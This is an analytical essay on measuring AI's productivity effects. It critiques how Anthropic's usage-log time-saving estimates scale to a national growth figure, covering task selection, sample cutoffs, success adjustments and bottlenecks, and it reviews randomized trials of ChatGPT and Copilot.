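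How much this matters depends on what the extra work is worth. Someone who would have skipped the 90-minute report, but writes it in 18 minutes with AI, presumably values it at between 18 and 90 minutes of their time. The gain is therefore between 0 and 72 minutes, but the judge always credits 72. If the value of such reports is spread evenly between 18 and 90 minutes, the average gain is 36 minutes, half the credited amount.

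The same reasoning limits how much task substitution can lower the overall estimate. Suppose people used AI to finish in 20 hours what would have taken 100 hours unaided, a fivefold speed-up. If 27 of the 100 hours were extra work with the same time saving, that work took 5.4 hours and was worth at least that much. Valuing it at 5.4 hours instead of 27 lowers the speed-up to 3.9x. If the extra share is 47 percent, METR's figure, the speed-up falls to 3.1x. Task substitution could therefore greatly reduce the estimated gain, but on these figures it would not eliminate it. Anthropic also suggests that small fixes may add up to larger efficiency gains later, in which case people may have undervalued some of the extra work when they chose to do it.

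### Measuring the old day or the new one

Deng's example of a researcher who codes for four hours with a 4x speed-up and then spends four hours in meetings gave an overall gain of 2.5x. That figure answers a particular question, which is how long the researcher's present output would have taken without AI. Suppose that before AI the researcher also spent four hours on each. Asking how long that old day's work would take now gives a much lower figure:

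| Work to be done | Coding, hours without AI | Meetings, hours | Total without AI | Total with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6x |
| The new day's work | 16 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.5x |

Both figures are valid. They differ because of what economists call an index-number problem, which arises whenever they measure the cost of living. If the price of chicken halves, people buy more chicken. Prices then seem to have fallen further for the basket of goods people buy now than for the one they used to buy. In the researcher's case, the hours needed to produce a piece of code fell, as the price of chicken did, and the researcher produced four times as much code.

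A common compromise is to take the geometric mean of the two answers, as US statisticians do when they calculate real GDP. Here that gives the square root of 1.6 × 2.5, or 2x. This is also the right answer in the Cobb–Douglas case, in which people keep dividing their time the same way when one task gets faster. If coding that used to take an hour always required an hour of meetings, the researcher would instead spend 1.6 hours coding and 6.4 hours in meetings, and both methods would give 1.6x. The two methods differ only because the researcher's mix of work shifted toward the task that AI sped up.

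Logs cover only the new day because they begin once someone is already using AI, and by then the person may have taken on different work. They omit the earlier four hours of coding by hand and the meetings in both periods. In this example, a log would show only a 4x speed-up.

Anthropic's national estimate combines the two days. It takes its speed-ups from conversations in the new one and bases its weights on O*NET's job descriptions, which mostly reflect how people worked before AI. In the researcher's case, giving coding half the weight would again produce 2x, but that would be right only if AI sped up the old coding tasks as much as the new ones. This is doubtful if the extra coding is largely tasks that AI does especially well.

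Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the group with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Participants could not switch to tasks that suited their model. However, the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it does not measure the speed-up over unaided work.

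### Early adopters and people who stay

The people in the logs are also a selected group. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index series on how people use Claude, examined a sample of conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful.

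Part of this gap came from the choice of tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when the company also controlled for the model, the type of use and the user's country. Anthropic thinks people may get better at using Claude with practice. If so, the gains from AI would grow as today's beginners become more experienced.

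But the same pattern could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and half in 60 percent. After six months, 40 of the more successful people remain, but only 20 of the others. Their average success rate is 73 percent, compared with 70 percent for a new group of sign-ups. This is survivorship bias, because people who leave disappointed drop out of the data. Self-selection could have a similar effect if early adopters were more skilled to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, and comparing people doing the same task does not rule out either.

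Following the same people over time would help separate learning from other explanations. The outside researchers could not do this because each study drew a new random sample (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Experiments have a similar problem. METR found that developers increasingly declined to take part in its experiments because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

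Users' knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than how long they have had an account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Novices at a task reached "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, while people with intermediate or greater expertise reached it 28 to 33 percent of the time. If later adopters know less about the work they bring, applying today's savings to them would overstate the gain. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly.

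The users' occupations are also far from typical of the US workforce. About 30 percent of the roughly 9,700 users in a later Anthropic survey worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which account for 4 percent of US employment. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. If so, a calculation that matches conversations to O*NET tasks would count the time a manager saves on a spreadsheet as time saved by analysts.

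### Trends in the logs and trends in productivity

Anthropic plans to track its time-saving estimates as part of the Economic Index. A constant error in the judge would largely cancel out of such a series, but a change in who uses the product and what for would not. According to Anthropic, use of the Claude.ai chat service changed noticeably in just three months:

| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
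|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Share of the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Average hourly US wage for the tasks | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Schooling needed to understand the user's messages | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |

Some students were on winter break, and a wave of sign-ups in February brought in more casual users, who asked about sports results and product comparisons. Meanwhile, programmers were moving from the chat service to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts under its programming interface, or API, the channel through which other software sends requests to Claude. The estimated time a person would need for a task without AI also fell by about two minutes. These changes do not mean that Claude had become less useful for any particular task.

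When users move tasks between products, the average speed-up can fall in every product even if each task takes as long as before. Suppose people use chat for 50 simple questions with a 2x speed-up and 50 coding tasks with a 4x speed-up, and use Claude Code for 50 larger jobs with an 8x speed-up. The averages are 3x in chat and 8x in Claude Code. If 30 of the coding tasks move from chat to Claude Code and still have a 4x speed-up, the averages drop to about 2.6x in chat and 6.5x in Claude Code.

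This kind of migration has happened at OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the company's coding and work agent, Codex, has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT among its employees. Someone who had only OpenAI's internal ChatGPT logs might conclude that its staff were giving up on AI at work.

The mix of tasks in a sample also depends on its dates. Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to almost 50 percent on weekends. (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work.) On the day before the April 2026 US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a single week of data, while newer ones use continuous sampling, which makes such swings easier to spot.

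Researchers can reduce the problem by holding the mix of tasks fixed and recalculating the average, as in a price index with a fixed basket of goods. This doesn't correct for changes within each category. If people start bringing longer contracts to Claude, for example, "contract drafting" will contain different work even if its share of conversations stays the same.

### What counts as a task when agents do the work

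Treating one conversation as roughly one task is reasonable for chatbots but much less reliable for coding agents. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labels them as distinct tasks. If a 90-minute job becomes nine calls that the judge estimates at ten minutes each, the average task in the logs gets much shorter even though the job hasn't changed. Users type nothing between most of these calls, so the calls also contain little human time to compare with the estimated time without AI.

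Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code instead used the whole session as its unit. A typical session had about four user prompts, each followed by around ten actions from Claude and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. This avoids splitting up a job but can combine several jobs under one label, as when someone fixes a bug, puts the new version online and writes a memo about it in the same session. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which software runs the agent without a person, although Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity.

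Anthropic also measured the work in each session by price instead of time. Claude estimated what the job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and by that measure the value of an average session rose 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent. This change in the mix of work can't explain the whole increase, because the estimated value also rose within most kinds of work, including by 43 percent for building software and 32 percent for fixing it. But people may have been fitting more work into each session, which would raise its value without saving them any more time per job.

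A later edition of the Economic Index classifies conversations by their main output, such as a document, an email or an app. This is closer to what economists mean by production, but it still doesn't show how much human time went into the output. Anthropic reports that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The judge in Anthropic's original study based its estimate of the user's time partly on the number of messages, so it would probably estimate a much larger time saving for the post written in Claude Code, even if both users spent the same amount of time reading and correcting the draft.

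Supervising many agents makes the accounting harder still. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people built tools to monitor the agents instead. That work also takes time, but it doesn't belong to any single session. Running several agents at once has also spread beyond AI companies' own staff. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

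### Comparing logs from different companies

If logs showed how people in an occupation use AI in general, studies of different companies' products should find similar patterns. Scientists make a good test because three companies published studies of them within about two months of each other in late 2026. Anthropic published one. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) study scientists' use of ChatGPT, and in *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) study their use of Google's Gemini.

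| Product | Data | Main scientific uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 207,000 sessions, including Claude Code | Data analysis (34%) and writing (32%) |
| Claude Code | Included above | Data analysis (48%) |
| ChatGPT | Over 500,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | Reading and writing (over half) |
| Gemini | 15 million interactions, not all from scientists | General analysis, coding and manuscripts |

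Writing is a prominent use of all three companies' chat products, and none of the studies suggests that general chatbots have taken over much laboratory work. The balance between analysis and reading differs between the logs. Some of that difference probably reflects what people think each product is good at, and some comes from how the companies chose their samples and counted use. OpenAI studied academics enrolled in a special plan, whereas Anthropic looked for research sessions among people with consumer accounts. OpenAI also counted messages rather than sessions, so a scientist who revises a paper over 20 messages in one session appears 20 times in its data instead of once.

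Tasks also differ between products from the same company. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions that about half of Cowork use in May 2026 was for business operations and text-based work. Only a small share was for software, because developers tend to use Claude Code. In Claude Code, writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up about 56 percent of sessions. An estimate based only on Cowork would therefore credit gains to quite different occupations than one based only on Claude Code.

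Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute for company logs. Anthropic had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public dataset that leans toward casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude's users.

### Gains that the logs miss

Selection can also make an estimate too low. Anthropic's original calculation left out organizations' own accounts and the API, which companies use to run automated processes such as customer support. It also could not include work that the same people did with ChatGPT, Gemini, or the AI features in search engines and word processors. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialized AI models in science, for tasks such as prediction and data generation. Scientists tend to use these models alongside chatbots, and a chat log wouldn't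 show what the specialized models contributed.

Users' survey answers also suggest that the logs are incomplete. Anthropic asked people what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and the answers were consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that appeared in Claude's logs. Anthropic asked what AI could do, not what people had used it for, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic also notes that no one does every task in an occupation and that the survey mainly reached heavier users.

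AI tools that don't appear in the logs could add considerably to a worker's total gain. Suppose the researcher who codes four times as fast also has an AI note-taker in the video-call software, which cuts four hours of meetings to 3.2. Work that took eight hours without AI would then take 4.2 hours instead of 5, so the total gain would be 1.9x instead of 1.6x, but the coding logs would be the same.

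There is no reason to expect these missing savings to offset the effects of task selection. Omitting tools leaves savings out of the total, while task selection makes the recorded savings look typical of more work than they are. Combining every company's logs would recover many of the missing savings but still wouldn't show how much work people continued to do by hand.

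## Turning task savings into a national growth rate

Anthropic's national estimate combines time savings from chats with government data on US jobs and wages. The result depends at least as much on how many tasks have time savings as on how large those savings are.

### How Anthropic arrived at 1.8 points

Anthropic first calculated a log gain for each O*NET task, so an 80 percent time saving became a gain of 1.61. It assigned a gain of zero to tasks that did not appear in the sample.

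The next step was to weight the tasks. Claude received the full task list for each occupation and estimated how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each one. The prompt told it not to worry about whether the hours added up to 40, because Anthropic would rescale them afterward. For wages, Anthropic used government figures for May 2024. The whole calculation fits on one line:

total log gain = Σ W × h × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

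Here W is the occupation's share of US wages, h is the share of its working time spent on the task, and Σ is the sum over every task in every occupation.

By Claude's estimate, programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 percent analyzing and rewriting programs. If AI made both tasks five times as fast and changed nothing else, the occupation's log gain would be 0.38 × 1.61 = 0.61. If programmers earned 1 percent of US wages, they would add 0.0061 to the national total, or about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year for ten years.

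For the whole economy, the total came to about 0.18, or roughly 20 percent more output per hour. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8 percentage points a year. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain, general and operations managers for about 6 percent, and market research analysts and marketing specialists for 5 percent. Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the sample.

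The ten-year period is an assumption, because the logs provide evidence only about the size of the one-time gain. If the same gain took 20 years, it would add 0.9 points a year, and if it took five, it would add 3.6. Anthropic also assumes that by the end of the decade everyone in the US economy will use AI for every task in the sample. If people used it for only half of that work, the annual figure would be half as large. Anthropic also holds AI's abilities fixed at their late-2025 level throughout the decade, which could make the estimate too low. For these reasons, the company describes the figure as an exercise based on current usage, not a prediction.

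Multiplying by labor's share of income turns the 1.8 points into about 1.1 points of TFP growth. This conversion is reasonable if capital grows in line with output, but it can understate the effect on labor productivity when AI takes over tasks outright. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models this case. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI raises TFP by 3.1 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent. Dividing 3.1 by the paper's labor share of 0.6 would give only about 5 percent. Most of the difference is because computers and other capital replace workers on some tasks, and those workers then produce something else.

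### How much work receives a gain

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points requires savings in only a small part of the economy. If the average log gain was about 1.61, a total of 0.18 implies that about 11 percent of working time (0.18 ÷ 1.61) received a gain, or about four and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The 11 percent is weighted by wages, so an hour of work at $60 counts twice as much as an hour at $30.

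This figure is rough because Anthropic did not publish the average log gain across the tasks it credited. The implied share would be about 8 percent if the average speed-up were 10x instead of 5x, and 16 percent if it were 3x.

Korinek and colleagues use a different measure and get a similar share. They estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks, based on where people use Claude significantly for work. The average is 22 percent in management, professional, sales and office occupations and 1 percent in all others. They give half weight to use in which Claude only assists a worker, and they count tasks with little Claude use as zero.

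They are much more cautious about the size of the gain. Their scenarios start from log gains of 0.30 to 0.45 per task, based on field trials and companies at the frontier of AI use. They describe these values as about a quarter of the 1.6 from Claude conversations. With a log gain of 0.4 on 11 percent of working time, Anthropic's formula gives 0.45 percentage points a year instead of 1.8, still assuming universal adoption. Peter McCrory co-wrote both this paper and the original study.

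### Why a larger sample gives a larger estimate

The share of work that receives a gain depends on how many conversations Anthropic analyzes. Its first sample had 100,000, and for privacy reasons the company includes only tasks that appear at least 15 times, or in 0.015 percent of that sample. The January 2026 report used a million conversations, so tasks one-tenth as common could qualify under the same rule. When Anthropic assigned a gain to all the qualifying tasks, the estimate rose to roughly 5 percentage points a year.

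Anthropic reported this result in a footnote. For its main estimate it raised the cutoff to 200 conversations, or 0.02 percent of the sample, and said it chose this number because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. The January report's "replication" of 1.8 on Claude.ai data is therefore not independent confirmation. API data also gave 1.8 with the same cutoff, and the method did not guarantee that match. But Anthropic's explanation is that API use covers fewer tasks with larger speed-ups, and that these two differences happen to offset each other.

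Here is how the cutoff would treat four tasks that make up different shares of all conversations:

| Share of conversations | Expected count in 100,000 | Counts with a cutoff of 15? | Expected count in 1 million | Counts with a cutoff of 15? | Counts with a cutoff of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | Yes | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 10 | No | 100 | Yes | No |
| 0.002% | 2 | No | 20 | Yes | No |
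| 0.0005% | 0.5 | No | 5 | No | No |

The second and third tasks go from no gain to a full gain because Anthropic sampled more conversations, even though neither AI nor the economy has changed. At a log gain of 1.6, an estimate of 5 points a year implies that about 31 percent of working time receives a gain, compared with 11 percent for the published figure. The difference, about a fifth of all wage-weighted working time, would belong to tasks that appear between 15 and 199 times in a million conversations.

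A larger sample would raise the figure further. With enough conversations, almost every task in O*NET would turn up 15 times, including physical ones, because some people ask Claude questions about laying bricks or cleaning kitchens. If every task in the economy became five times faster, the formula would give 16 points a year.

One argument for the cutoff of 15 conversations is that the calculation assumes universal adoption, and 15 conversations suggest that people can use AI for some part of a task. A cutoff of 200 would leave out that potential. But it would also give more protection against errors, because Claude matches conversations to tasks, and mislabeling just 15 in a million could create a gain for a task that nobody does with AI. A few users' savings are also weak evidence about the rest of the task.

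Neither cutoff accounts for how many people do a task. Suppose 3 million workers do one task, which appears in 300 of the sampled Claude conversations, and 5,000 workers do another, which appears in 150. The second group uses Claude about 300 times as much per worker, but a cutoff of 200 conversations would assign the full gain to the first task and none to the second.

Korinek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating the share of tasks that AI affects from the share of task instances that people do with AI. A contract-review task can then count as affected even if people review only one contract in ten with AI. Anthropic's original formula, by contrast, applies the median gain to either all of a task's working time or none of it.

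The same effect complicates Anthropic's evidence that AI is spreading to more jobs. The company had earlier found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of jobs. By January 2026 the figure was 49 percent, but Anthropic calculated it by combining data from its reports. A combined count can't fall as more data comes in, and it can rise even if people's use of AI stays the same.

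### Adjusting for failed tasks

The best-known revision in the January report adjusts the estimate for reliability. Claude judged that it had completed the user's task successfully in 67 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 49 percent of API records. Anthropic multiplied each task's log gain by that task's success rate, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data. The common summary that Anthropic cut its estimate to about 1.0 comes from the API figure.

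For Claude.ai, multiplying 1.8 by the average success rate gives the published 1.2. For the API, the same calculation gives 0.9 rather than the published 1.0, so Claude was probably somewhat more successful on the tasks that carry the most weight in the economy than on the average API request.

Multiplying log gains by success rates is a fairly generous way to account for failure. Anthropic's justification is that a task may consist of several smaller ones, and that workers use AI only for those where it is effective. This leaves out the time people lose when they try AI and it fails. The table compares different assumptions for a job that takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, at a success rate of 67 percent:

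| Assumption about failures | Average time | Speed-up | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never fails | 18 minutes | 5x | 1.61 |
| Log gain multiplied by 0.67, as in Anthropic's revision | 31 minutes | 2.9x | 1.08 |
| User knows in advance which third of the work AI will fail at, and does it by hand | 42 minutes | 2.2x | 0.77 |
| User tries AI on every job, and redoes a third of them by hand | 48 minutes | 1.9x | 0.63 |

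If the last row described every task, the national estimate would be about 0.7 points a year instead of 1.2. That is probably too pessimistic, because a failed attempt often produces something useful. The third row is harder to dismiss, because it includes no wasted time and its log gain is still well below the one from Anthropic's method.

The adjustment also doesn't include the time people spend checking successful work. Anthropic introduced it partly in response to the criticism that workers must validate AI output, but users have to check correct answers too, because they don't yet know which ones are correct.

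#### What the success judge can miss

Claude judges the success of its own work from the transcript. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of a human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts in which users had given feedback. It used internal and synthetic data for the API. Ratings from a simple prompt matched the human ratings better than those from a complex one.

Many failures leave no trace in a transcript. A user may discover an invented citation the next day, or a client may reject the report. Someone who gives up and does the work by hand may just close the window. The human researcher had only the same text to read, so agreement between the two raters would not reveal these cases. Claude may also overlook an error for the same reason it made the error.

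For API records, the judge could be wrong in either direction because each record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If a coding agent writes a faulty function in one call and repairs it in the next, the judge counts a failure even though the job succeeds. It can also count successes if every call looks fine but the finished program does the wrong thing.

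Success rates also depend on who uses the model and for what. Anthropic notes that if people avoid tasks they expect AI to fail at, the recorded rates overstate how well it would do on all tasks. Universal adoption would bring in some of the avoided tasks and many new users, who succeed less often than experienced users in Anthropic's data.

Longer tasks fail more often. In the API data, the success rate was around 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour, 50 percent at about 3.5 hours, and roughly 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more. In Claude.ai conversations, success declined more slowly, and a straight-line extrapolation reached 50 percent at about 19 hours, perhaps because users correct the model along the way. Any time users spend on corrections reduces the time they save.

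### Bottlenecks within a job

A teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. To account for this, Anthropic recalculated its estimate with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which allows slow tasks to hold back the rest of a job. The company thanked the economist Pascual Restrepo for suggesting the exercise. For each occupation, the formula is

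job speed-up = (Σ h × sᵖ)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

where s is the speed-up on each task, h is the task's share of working time, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tasks without a recorded gain have s = 1.

Suppose AI makes half of a job five times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1, and the job speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5/5 + 0.5/1) = 1.7x. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the weighted sum of log gains in Anthropic's original method, and the speed-up is √5, or 2.2x. At an elasticity of 1.5, p is one third, and the speed-up is (0.5 × 1.71 + 0.5)³ = 2.5x.

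Anthropic's formula is harsher on slow tasks than the one economists usually use. It combines what a worker would produce if the hours spent on each task stayed as they were. A real worker could move some of the time saved on the fast task to the slow one. With that freedom, the formula becomes (Σ h × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)), and the same job gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Hours on each task stay the same (Anthropic's formula) | Worker can divide the hours differently |
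|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1x | 1.7x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 1 | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 1.5 | 2.5x | 2.6x |

The difference is clearest in the first row. If every lesson plan needs an hour of teaching, a teacher who still spends half the day planning ends up with four surplus plans for each lesson taught, but could teach more lessons by moving the spare time into the classroom.

If every job had 11 percent of its time sped up fivefold, Anthropic's formula at an elasticity of 0.5 would give a national figure of 0.9 points a year, the same as the company's published result for Claude.ai. If workers could divide their time differently among tasks, the figure would be 1.3. So a good part of the drop from 1.8 to 0.9 comes from holding hours fixed, not from the low elasticity itself.

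Anthropic published these estimates, in percentage points of annual labor productivity growth:

| Elasticity | Adjusted for success? | Minimum conversations per task | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 200 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | No | 200 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Yes | 200 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | No | 200 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | No | 200 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | No | 15 | about 5 | not published |

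The API figures vary more with the elasticity because API use involves fewer tasks and occupations. Large gains on a few tasks add little to productivity if the remaining tasks limit how much a worker can finish, but they add a lot if workers can specialize in the faster tasks.

The corrections for success and for bottlenecks overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. The success correction cuts the Claude.ai estimate by a third at an elasticity of 1, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 at an elasticity of 0.5. Once slow tasks take up most of the day, it matters less whether AI makes the fast ones 5x or 3x as fast.

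Economists have little direct evidence on which elasticity applies to tasks within a job. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that some other estimates are below one and others are above it. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5, which Korinek and colleagues say is based on evidence about how easily capital replaces labor. None of this evidence directly measures whether a lawyer can make up for slow negotiations with faster drafting.

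Anthropic also applied the bottleneck formula only within occupations, and added up the gains across occupations as if the elasticity between them were one. But faster lawyers may have to wait for judges, and faster programmers for the people who decide what to build. If such bottlenecks are common, even the lower estimates could be too high. Korinek and colleagues apply an elasticity of 0.5 to all tasks in the economy, and they solve their model exactly because simple weighted sums may be inaccurate for large gains. For a log gain of 0.45 on 12 percent of the economy's work, the weighted sum gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, close to the exact solution's 2.9 percent.

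With strong bottlenecks, extending AI to more tasks raises productivity much more than speeding up the tasks it already does. In the earlier example, where AI does half of a job five times as fast, Anthropic's formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a job speed-up of 1.7x. Doing that half instantly would raise the job speed-up only to 2x, while extending the fivefold speed-up to 90 percent of the job would raise it to 3.6x. Jones similarly argues that growth in the whole economy will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated. A rising average time saving in the logs may therefore be less useful to a forecaster than evidence that people have started using AI for tasks it could not do before.

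### What a list of tasks leaves out

All these calculations treat a job as a list of separate tasks, each taking a known share of the working day. Weighting tasks by time is clearly better than counting them. In the January report, Claude covered only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of them was entering data from source documents, which takes up most of their time. For microbiologists, it covered half of the tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes the longest.

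Claude estimates the weights, however, and Anthropic calls them approximate. Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but the rescaling step can introduce a systematic error that would not. Suppose a consultant works 40 hours a week, including eight hours writing reports and eight coordinating with colleagues, and the task list omits coordination. Report-writing takes 20 percent of the week. If Claude estimates the hours for the listed tasks correctly, they add up to 32, and rescaling them to 100 percent raises the share for report-writing to 25 percent. The estimated gain from faster reports is then a quarter too high.

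AI can also create work that isn't on the task list, such as monitoring agents. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical knowledge and implementation. If people spend more of their day deciding what agents should do and whether to trust the results, task weights from before AI will become less accurate as AI spreads.

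Task-by-task estimates can also miss the extra time saved, and the extra risk of error, when AI does several linked tasks without a check after each one. Suppose an analyst gathers data, runs a model and writes a summary, spending 30 minutes on each. If AI does each step almost instantly and the analyst spends 10 minutes checking each result, the job takes 30 minutes instead of 90, a 3x speed-up. If the analyst checks only the final summary, for 12 minutes, the speed-up is 7.5x. But if each step is right 90 percent of the time and errors carry through, the summary is right only 73 percent of the time.

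*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this kind of reorganization. Firms choose how to group steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, and workers check the AI's output at the end of a chain of steps, so a fixed task list would become outdated as firms reorganize. But the paper also gives the standard approach some support, because under certain conditions the reorganized firms add up to an economy that follows the same kind of CES formula, with the work of managing AI and the remaining manual work as separate inputs. The paper assumes an elasticity of substitution below one between these inputs, so bottlenecks remain even after firms have reorganized jobs.

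Dividing jobs into tasks also lets readers identify and test the assumptions behind a national estimate. Someone who thinks Claude overstates the time programmers spend writing code can substitute a measured figure and recalculate the total. That would be much harder with a single overall judgment about how much more productive programmers have become.

A fixed list can also make the estimate too low. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's productivity at the task level has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. They conclude that the main benefit of automation comes from handing tasks to machines that keep improving quickly. Anthropic's calculation includes the time saved when AI first speeds up a task but none of the later improvement.

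Critics of the bottleneck argument question whether the slow tasks will stay slow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, objects to his assumption that production needs a fixed set of tasks and expects AI to be more general-purpose than he does. If AI could eventually do every task in a job, the low elasticity would delay the gains but not limit them. Usage logs are weak evidence on whether AI could do so, because a task can be missing from the logs even if AI is able to do it.

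## What randomized experiments find

Experiments can measure how long similar work takes without AI, which an AI judge can only estimate. Their results range from a 56 percent time saving to a 19 percent increase in working time. Many of the best-known experiments tested AI from before 2025, so they now mostly show what earlier AI could do. They still help explain why estimates differ, because some of the largest differences come from how researchers chose the tasks and counted the users.

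### Assigned tasks in the early experiments

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023. They assigned writing tasks typical of each person's occupation, such as press releases, analysis plans and delicate emails. Everyone did one task without AI and then a second, for which a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5). On the second task, the group without ChatGPT averaged 27 minutes, and the group with access averaged 11 minutes, or 40 percent, less. Professionals who graded the texts without knowing who had access rated the work of the group with access 18 percent higher.

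The 40 percent time saving is an average over everyone who had access to ChatGPT, including the fifth who chose not to use it. In the comparison group, 10 to 20 percent used it anyway. So only 60 to 70 percent of participants used ChatGPT because they were given access. If those people account for the whole 11-minute difference, they saved an average of about 16 to 18 minutes each, or at least roughly 60 percent.

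That is fairly close to the 80 percent in Anthropic's logs, even though GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model. But the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Most participants barely edited its text. Those who said they edited it were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and longer editing did not lead to higher grades.

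Sida Peng and colleagues ran an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked developers to build a very basic web server in JavaScript that passed a set of visible tests. Developers with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), and less experienced developers gained more. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that most software work is nothing like this task, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training.

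### Access and use in real workplaces

When a company gives a random group of employees access to AI, many of them don't use it. Researchers can report the effect of access, averaged over everyone in the group, or the effect of use, which attributes the whole difference to the people who used the AI. If 40 of 100 workers start using a tool and the group's average output rises by 4 percent, the effect of use is 10 percent.

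*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomized trials of Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was mainly an autocomplete tool. Using Copilot increased the number of pull requests developers completed each week by an estimated 26 percent. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with an increase of about 6 to 46 percent.

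The individual trials were even less precise. The estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft (standard error 13 points), 18 percent at Accenture (19 points) and 54 percent at the manufacturer (43 points). Accenture had abandoned another trial when a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants, and including its incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent. Since 30 to 40 percent of developers never tried Copilot, the average effect of giving developers access was well below 26 percent.

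The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial covered a larger part of the working week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. For six months, a randomly chosen half had Copilot, an AI tool, built into their email, meeting and word-processing software. Microsoft's records showed how long people spent in these programs, but not what they wrote.

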